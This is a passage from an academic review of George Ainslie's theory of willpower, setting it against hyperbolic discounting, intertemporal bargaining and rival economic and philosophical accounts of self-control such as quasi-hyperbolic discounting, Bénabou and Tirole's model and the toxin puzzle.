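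Another doubt is whether people can learn anything from evidence they produce on purpose. In a 1984 study by Quattrone and Tversky, people kept their hands in cold water for longer when told that this indicated a strong heart, although doing so does nothing for the heart. Holton sees no such problem with temptation, because someone who refrains from smoking in order to be a person who can refrain really is refraining. That is true today, but the smoker also wants to know whether they will refrain next month, and an exceptional effort made to prove a point may be a poor guide to that.

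### Evidence from a game and from thought experiments

If successive motivational states bargain in the way Ainslie describes, one lapse should do more harm than one success does good. Monterosso, Ainslie and colleagues (2002), in *The fragility of cooperation*, looked for this asymmetry in cooperation between people. Forty-five pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for money, typically for about 1,800 rounds. Once a pair had settled into steady cooperation or defection, the experimenters falsely told each player that the other had switched, and then that the other had switched back.

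Pairs settled into cooperation more often than into defection, but cooperation was much easier to disturb. False reports changed cooperators' choices more than defectors' (p = 0.006), and the disruption lasted longer (p < 0.001). A single reported defection canceled the effect of four reported cooperations. When the experimenters instead reported one defection to cooperating players, seven reports of renewed cooperation did not fully restore their cooperation.

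The asymmetry resembles the one between a dieter's single lapse and a week of good behaviour. But the players in this experiment could retaliate against each other, which Bratman says a person's successive selves cannot do. The experiment shows that trust between two people is fragile in the way the theory requires of trust within one person, but not whether the two kinds of fragility have the same cause.

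The theory is difficult to test directly because an experimenter who adds outside rewards or penalties changes the incentives it describes. Ainslie therefore uses thought experiments, including one by his colleague John Monterosso. In it, a smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does now. Lecture audiences agree that she has no reason to refuse the cigarette. They say the same if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Monterosso and Ainslie conclude that abstaining matters to her only as a precedent.

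The audiences' answers match the table above, where taking the 6 units is worth 1 unit more in either column. But fixing the smoker's future rules out every way today's cigarette could lead to more, including a renewed craving for nicotine. The story therefore shows that she abstains for the sake of later choices, but it can't show that today's choice affects them by changing what she expects of herself.

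*The Toxin Puzzle* (Gregory Kavka, 1983) describes another of these thought experiments. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and the recipient may then decide not to drink. Since the recipient will have no reason to drink by the afternoon, it is hard to see how anyone who understands the offer could form the intention. Kavka rules out side bets, hypnotists and forgetting the facts. He allows that a promise to oneself might help, but only for "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from one.

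Ainslie thinks most people are a little like this. In his more realistic version, a film actor has to look terrified in a scene before a toboggan run. He cannot fake the fear, so he has to intend to make the run himself, even though a stuntman is ready to replace him after the scene. Ainslie's solution is for the actor to stake the credibility of his future intentions. If he backs out, he will find it harder to believe himself the next time he resolves to face something frightening. This makes the intention possible, but only by adding an incentive that Kavka deliberately excluded. Ainslie's case is stronger as a claim about ordinary life, where people cannot exclude that incentive.

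Ainslie takes his audiences' discomfort with the puzzle as evidence that the usual view of intention is missing something. He treats his explanation of what is missing as a separate claim, and philosophers have proposed other explanations. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* reports that the most popular response is to argue, as Ainslie does, that drinking the toxin is rational after all. The paper argues that this response fails. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, describes continuing disagreement about which limits on intention the puzzle reveals.

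A thought experiment can still count as evidence when it draws on an experience that everyone recognises. Ainslie notes that remembering a thought one couldn't put into words is enough to refute the claim that people think only in words. He accepts that a survey is necessary when some people might not share the intuition. By that standard, Monterosso's smoker is fairly good evidence, but the toxin puzzle is poor evidence.

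Ainslie's own interviews also raise a difficulty for his theory, which explains willpower by the perception that today's choice is a test case. He asked people who were trying to break a bad habit whether a lapse today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, and they were almost as likely to answer no as yes. He responds that people notice little about their own willpower and that a well-designed story can draw out knowledge they cannot report directly. He may be right, but then the way a question is put strongly affects the answer, and nearly all the audiences heard the stories from Ainslie himself.

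### What personal rules cost

Ainslie does not think that more willpower is always better. A person who relies on precedents has to judge each act by whether it would count as a lapse, and this can matter more than what the act is worth. A dieter may offend a host or give up a meal with great sentimental value to protect a personal rule. Ainslie describes a restrained eater at a buffet who thinks less about how hungry she is than about whether her plate looks like a lapse. This legalism follows directly from relying on precedents, because even a sensible exception can make the next one easier.

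Rules also make lapses more serious. For an abstainer, a single drink is also evidence that abstinence has failed. A sudden loss of control often follows, which psychologists call the abstinence violation effect. A study Ainslie cites (Maisto and colleagues, 1977) counts against the idea that this happens because alcohol itself stimulates the appetite for more. Alcoholic volunteers drank a punch containing either alcohol or a placebo that tasted the same. Those who believed they had drunk alcohol felt craving, but the alcohol itself had no such effect. The result gives less specific support to self-prediction, since people may simply have learned to expect more drink after the first.

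A person may contain the damage by no longer trying in the area where the lapses occur, which Ainslie calls a lapse district. A woman who decides that she will never be able to resist cigarettes can go on trusting herself with money, but inside the district she no longer has anything to lose by giving in. Similarly, someone who panics on one bridge may stop crossing bridges altogether. Failure spreads from one area to another in some cases and not in others, which Holton lists among the features of the will that Ainslie sets out to explain. Lapse districts can account for this variation afterwards, but predicting it would require knowing where a person will draw the boundary.

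Rules also give people a motive to overlook their lapses, because a lapse they do not notice cannot weaken their confidence in the rule. A drinker with a limit of two glasses has a reason to buy larger glasses and not to ask how much they hold. Overlooking lapses preserves the person's confidence for a while but makes the rule less and less effective.

Strict rules can also displace better ones. A limit of 1,200 calories a day is easier to check than a resolution to eat sensibly and enjoy life. When the two conflict, the dieter can excuse a departure from the vague resolution but not from the limit, so she tends to keep the limit even when she would be better off without it. Ainslie therefore regards anorexia nervosa and obsessive-compulsive personality disorder as failures of an overly rigid will. His most extreme example is a man so afraid of his anger at his mother that he becomes unable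 to step on cracks in the pavement, because the old rhyme says that this would break her back. The psychoanalytic explanation is conjecture, but such a rule would last because the man can check it at every step.

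## Objections and rival theories from economists and philosophers

### The economists' curve

Most economists who study self-control accept that preferences reverse, but they draw a different curve. David Laibson introduced it in the 1990s, adapting a formula that Phelps and Pollak had used in 1968 for how one generation weighs its own interests against those of the next. An immediate reward keeps its full value A. Any delayed reward is worth

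V = β × A × δ^D

δ and D mean the same as in exponential discounting. The new term, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of every delayed reward. Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and a person can have 6 units or wait one step longer for 10. While both rewards are in the future, they are worth 3 and 5, so the person prefers the larger one. Once the smaller reward is immediate, they are worth 6 and 5, and the preference reverses. Economists call this model quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

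Beyond the present moment, this model is the same as the exponential one, so economists can keep most of their mathematics. Ainslie notes that they can still derive a single predicted choice from a person's incentives. George Loewenstein gave β a psychological basis by suggesting that aroused appetites and emotions make people impatient. Arousal clearly has this effect, but people also put off dull tasks that arouse no appetite.

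In his 2012 paper, Ainslie argued that the quasi-hyperbolic curve predicts the benefit of bundling so weakly that it almost contradicts it. Whether he is right depends on δ and on the spacing of the choices. With β = 0.5, bundling two of these choices is enough to favour patience if δ = 1, but it takes four if δ = 0.9 and the choices are five steps apart. At the same spacing with δ = 0.794, the value in Ainslie's example, no series is long enough, because waiting loses 2.03 units on the first choice and gains only 0.45 over an endless run of later ones. Even at this δ, five choices are enough if the choice recurs at every step, but no number is enough if it recurs at every second step.

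Ainslie's case therefore rests on his claim that a δ close to 1 needs explaining. He points out that infants discount steeply, as do adults seeking relief from noise, and that the low rates people apply to their finances are at one extreme of what researchers find. If everyone starts out discounting steeply, only a curve with a high tail lets them become patient by bundling. An economist could answer that parents and schools impose patience first and that bundling works once δ is high enough. Ainslie agrees that children are first controlled by social pressure, but does not count this as self-control. Researchers would have to follow children and see whether bundling helps them while they still discount steeply to settle the question.

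Ainslie acknowledges that his own model does not predict a unique choice from a person's prior incentives. Two drinkers with the same k and the same opportunities may end up behaving differently because one of them interpreted an early lapse as an exception. He suspects that this is why economists have avoided the model. He compares the drinker to a molecule of water, whose path is chaotic although water reliably flows downhill. The comparison is fair only if the theory predicts an overall tendency in behavior. It does to some extent, since it implies that longer series and clearer boundaries should make abstinence more common.

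### What foresight does without precedents

Economists usually treat someone with changing preferences as a series of players in a game. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) traces the approach to Strotz, who distinguished three types of people. The spendthrift does not foresee the changes, the precommitter binds herself at the start, and the thrifty or "sophisticated" person cannot bind herself but plans around what her later selves will do. The sophisticated person's plan is an intrapersonal equilibrium if, at each date, following it is her best choice given that she will follow it afterwards.

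This kind of foresight can make things worse. Suppose someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can use a voucher once, for 3 units this week, 5 in the second week, 8 in the third or 13 in the fourth. The spendthrift plans to wait for the 13, but takes the 8 in the third week, when the 13 counts as only 6.5. The sophisticated person foresees that she would take the 8 in the third week. In the second week, that 8 would count as only 4, so she would take the 5. This week, that 5 counts as only 2.5, so she takes the 3.

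Personal rules do not help her, because in the usual version of the game a plan depends only on the date and the person's present circumstances. Yesterday's lapse matters only if it changed those circumstances. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) found a way for a lapse to do that. They built on Ainslie's account but kept the quasi-hyperbolic curve, and assumed that people do not know how strong their will is. People discover its strength during a craving but cannot accurately recall the feeling later. They may remember giving in, though, and a remembered lapse is evidence of a weak will.

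A made-up example shows how this works. Each morning of a weekend, a man can start drinking, which is worth 2 units, or try to stay sober. If he tries, a craving comes in the afternoon. If he holds out, he loses 3 units then and gains 8 later. If he gives in, he gains 3, because half a sober day is better than none. In the morning, the drink tempts him as if it were worth 4. Trying is worth 5 if he will hold out and 3 if he won't, so he tries only if he thinks his will is more likely to be strong than weak.

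Suppose he thinks so but is wrong. On Saturday afternoon, resisting the craving feels like a loss of 5.5 units, and holding out otherwise brings only 5 more than giving in, so he would drink if nothing else were at stake. But if he drinks and remembers it on Sunday, he will know that his will is weak, won't try, and will get 2 units instead of 3. If he does not discount Sunday further, he holds out whenever the chance of remembering a lapse is above one half.

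Bénabou and Tirole's model explains why a later self should respect a precedent, which Ainslie's account does not fully explain. In their model, Sunday's self responds to Saturday's lapse because it has learned something about the man's will. The mechanism works even over two days, whereas a bargain based only on predictions collapses if everyone knows which choice is the last. The model also implies that a child whose parents enforce good behaviour learns nothing about the strength of his own will, and may be less willing to test it as an adult. It further implies that people with little confidence in themselves may treat trivial choices as tests and become compulsive, especially if they cannot check their own excuses.

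Bénabou and Tirole's theory depends on imperfect memory, which Ainslie considers a roundabout way of making self-prediction necessary. Their evidence for imperfect memory includes studies in which people's later judgements of painful medical procedures differed from what they had reported at the time. But someone who has fought the same craving for twenty years should have little left to learn about their will, unless it changes, so the theory implies that they have less and less reason to fear a lapse. Ainslie's theory implies that a lapse would still put all their future sobriety at stake, which fits better with the caution of alcoholics who have been sober for decades.

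Bénabou and Tirole also wanted to avoid the endless number of equilibria that appear when a person who knows their own β plays the game forever. Their simplest version has only one equilibrium, but several become possible again once the model includes excuses, which are central to Ainslie's theory. Excuses enter the model when cravings vary in strength, because people then have to decide whether a lapse came from weakness or from unusual circumstances.

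### Planners, doers and costly temptation

Other economists divide the person into parts. In Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 model, a farsighted planner tries to restrain a doer who cares only about the present. In Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 version, a long-run self can change what its short-run selves want, but loses some utility by doing so.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) model temptation without any change of preference. In their model, resisting a temptation reduces the value of a choice by the difference between the pull of the most tempting option and the pull of the option chosen. Suppose a salad is worth 10 to a diner on reflection and a burger 4, but the burger also has a pull of 4 and the salad has none. If she orders the salad, she gets 10 minus 4, or 6, which is still better than the burger's 4. In a restaurant without burgers, the same salad would be worth 10. The model explains why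 people pay to avoid temptations they expect to resist, which a preference reversal alone does not.

Ainslie objects that these models give self-control a separate supply of motivation without explaining where it comes from. He also argues that they mispredict effort. If the effort of self-control must match the strength of the temptation, firm abstainers should find it as hard as waverers do, but people who are sure they won't give in find it easy. Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days report little difficulty in abstaining on the Sabbath. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that smoking is not a real option for these people on the Sabbath, so it does not tempt them. But cigarettes are still within reach, and the model does not explain why smoking is no longer an option.

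Intermediate motives are also a problem for the division into planner and doer. Ainslie's example is someone preparing an ill-advised practical joke, who has to ignore his better judgement but also keep himself from laughing and giving the joke away too early. His wish to play the joke is impulsive relative to his better judgement and self-controlled relative to the urge to laugh, so it cannot belong permanently to either the planner or the doer.

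### Keeping a resolution without a bargain

Some philosophers think a person can keep a resolution without staking anything on it. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends "resolute choice", in which a person adopts the best plan and carries it out even when she would choose differently without it. With the voucher, she waits for the 13 units. McClennen argues that this is rational because resolute people do better by their own standards than sophisticated ones. His theory applies to one-time resolutions, where there is no series to put at stake. It is less clear what moves a resolute person to wait in the third week, when she values the 8 units more. Ainslie reports that McClennen later appealed to a person's sympathy with their future selves, but thinks the underlying enforcement is the same as in his own theory.

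Richard Holton argues that strong-willed people do not reconsider their resolutions. Temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires, so after one glass of wine, a second seems harmless. Anyone who reconsiders at that point will probably decide to drink. His account explains why resisting can be tiring even when a person has no doubt about what is at stake. Ainslie objects that people sometimes reconsider and still refuse. He quotes William James's description of an effort of will in which "both alternatives are steadily held in view". Holton can reply that people may go over the reasons for a resolution without suspending it.

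Refusing to reconsider a plan becomes stubbornness if the refusal has no limits. Peterson and Vallentyne (2018) propose that a person should keep a reasonable plan unless she learns something she had not anticipated that would have made it unreasonable. A craving she foresaw is not a reason to stop, but a medical diagnosis might be. Their proposal covers when she should persist, but not what makes her do so. Chandra Sripada raises a similar objection to philosophers' techniques of self-control in general, arguing that a person needs a motive to start using them when the temptation is already the stronger desire. Ainslie's theory does supply such a motive.

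Natalie Gold treats the person as a team whose members are the self at different times. A member of a team can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", find the best combination of actions for the team, and then do her part. Applied to temptation, this removes the prisoner's dilemma, because she no longer asks how best to respond to the other selves. But if the team maximises today's discounted value, the best plan in a series of five choices is to take the 6 units now and wait on the other four occasions. Without discounting, that plan brings 46 units and waiting every time brings 50. Gold's account therefore requires the person to adopt a point of view from which the present has no special weight, and temptation may make her lose it.

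These theories differ from Ainslie's about the pianist's last night at the club. With no more performances at stake, bargaining gives him no reason to refuse the wine. A pianist who is resolute, who does not reconsider, or who reasons as a team would still refuse it. Ainslie could say that the pianist is also protecting his confidence in his resolutions generally. That may often be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any choice can then belong to a longer series.

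### Who notices the precedents?

Bargaining seems to require someone to remember yesterday's choice, decide whether today's is similar and predict the consequences. If no self is in charge of the interests, it is unclear who does this. The danger is that the theory needs a homunculus, a little person inside the person whose own willpower would have to be explained.

Ainslie (2017) argues that mental work of this kind also competes for reward, from paying attention to a sore toe to searching for a mathematical proof. Noticing a precedent would then be another rewarded activity. In his replies to critics, he says people may sense the question "am I going to go on doing this?" without formulating a resolution.

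Each player in the prisoner's dilemma is the whole smoker at a particular time, with all of her memory and intelligence, so her predictions require no inner agent. An interest in cigarettes is a set of behaviours and can't predict anything. Ainslie blurs this distinction when he writes of interests forestalling and evading one another. This is convenient shorthand, but the theory doesn't need it to be literally true.

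A harder problem for Ainslie's theory is that, if attention follows reward, a smoker who wants a cigarette has a motive not to notice that smoking it sets a precedent. Ainslie therefore has to explain when people have a motive to notice. Bénabou and Tirole address this by treating keeping records and rehearsing clear resolutions as rules that people must also have a reason to follow. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, argues that people need a further ability to recognise when self-control is called for, pick a suitable tactic and check whether it is working. Ainslie replies that much of this management happens without deliberate action. His reply avoids positing a homunculus, but it doesn't explain why some people manage so much better than others.

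Scott-Kakures asks whether hyperbolic discounting explains weakness of will or only represents it. A pair of crossing discount curves does little more than redescribe one lapse, but hyperbolic discounting also makes a separate prediction, that people will resist temptation better when they choose for a whole series of occasions at once. His other objection is harder to answer. Many philosophers are interested in the drinker who believes, even while reaching for the bottle, that it would be better not to drink. Discount curves describe a change of preference over time, not a conflict at a single moment. In *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie explains the drinker's belief as a faint personal rule that has failed to prevail. This accounts for his sense of conflict, but it treats his judgement about what is better as a bargaining move, which is not how it seems to him.

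### Resolve, suppression and habit

Ainslie revised his account of willpower in 2021. He had always equated it with resolve, in which a person treats the present choice as a test case for many later ones. He now recognised a second kind, suppression, in which a person keeps attention away from a temptation or reduces its appeal without weighing it again. He compares resolve to a legislator saving an unpopular measure by attaching it to a larger, more popular bill, and suppression to the legislator holding the floor and refusing to recognise opponents. Like holding the floor, suppression works only for a while, because people soon ask themselves whether the effort is worth it.

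Ainslie's division of willpower into suppression and resolve lets him reinterpret experiments in which people seemed to run out of willpower after a boring task as tests of suppression. Later work found that merely expecting an effortful task had the same effect as doing one, so the first task could not have used up a supply of willpower. Attempts to replicate the original effect have found it small or absent. Brain imaging also fits suppression, since the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is more active when people resist temptation and less active when they have precommitted themselves. Ainslie predicts that resolve will also reduce this activity, but the experiments he cites tested only external commitment.

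Direct evidence for resolve is still limited. In a 2019 experiment, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann asked two hundred adults to predict how much of a tedious task they would do on two occasions a week apart. The participants showed little awareness that they could learn something about the second occasion from their behaviour on the first. Ainslie answers that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they may not have thought of their predictions as resolutions.

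Ainslie treats habit as a result of willpower, not an alternative to it. A routine habit, such as dressing in a certain order, survives any number of exceptions, but what he calls a good habit, such as running every morning, can collapse after a few unexcused lapses. He notes that a runner may be delighted when a storm makes running impossible, which suggests that she has been keeping a bargain and doesn't simply prefer to run.

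In *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, one of the 26 commentaries published with the article, Ainslie's long-standing ally Ross (2021) argues that uncertainty matters more than delay. A bee may feed at the nearest flowers because she can see that no wasp is waiting there, while what is over the hill is unknown, rather than because she is impatient. Ross thinks that animals rarely face choices that differ only in timing, and that people create such choices by using culture and mathematics to turn vague uncertainty into measurable risk. He also doubts the picture of an inner market, since real markets work badly without regulation: "Resolve as Ainslie characterizes it requires good government."

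In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) saw no apparent disagreement that people discount hyperbolically. That understates Ross's challenge, because Ross accepts the hyperbolic pattern only on the assumption that animals are choosing between rewards at different times. Ainslie argues more convincingly that animals have little to be uncertain about in repeated trials with delays of a few seconds, and that risk reverses preferences only if it too is discounted roughly hyperbolically. This defends hyperbolic discounting of delay in the laboratory but does not show that delay is the main source of temptation outside it.

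Ainslie's colleague Monterosso also thinks the theory relies too heavily on the discount curve. He imagines two heroin users who can each order a delivery that will take an hour. One is in withdrawal now, while the other feels well but knows she will be in withdrawal when the drug arrives. If only the value of the reward on arrival counts, both should be equally tempted to order, which seems unlikely. Ainslie accepts that present arousal can make even unrelated rewards more tempting. Monterosso points out that this barely weakens the idea of resolve, which can work against any temporary change of preference. But it means that even perfectly exponential discounters might need willpower.

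Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, deny that smokers who abstain on the Sabbath show effortless resolve. If these smokers feel no urge to smoke, they have nothing to resist and need no willpower. If they do feel one, seeing the present choice as part of a larger pattern takes at least some mental work. Ainslie replies that this work is often trivial and that the rest of the disagreement is about how words are used. But the disagreement also affects the evidence, because an effortless abstainer supports his theory only if a bargain still maintains the habit, and the absence of an urge does not show that. Ainslie's own distinction between a bargain and a routine offers a test, since one unexcused cigarette should do far more damage to the bargain.

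Inzlicht and Friese make a more practical criticism in *Willpower is overrated*. People who score high on self-control report resisting temptation less often than others do. They have good habits, choose goals they actually want to pursue and arrange their lives so that temptations seldom arise. Some studies find that when people do resist, they fail more than half the time, and one found little connection between how regularly people used willpower and how much progress they made towards their goals.

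Ainslie replies that these findings concern suppression, and that good habits are what successful resolve looks like from the outside. He adds that avoiding temptation can itself take resolve, because just considering a second helping or a break from work is pleasant. He may be right, but a theory that counts both struggling and not struggling as willpower needs independent evidence of how the habits began. Studies that observe people's good habits at a single point in time cannot provide it. Researchers would have to follow people as they acquire a habit and see whether they go through a period of treating each occasion as a test.
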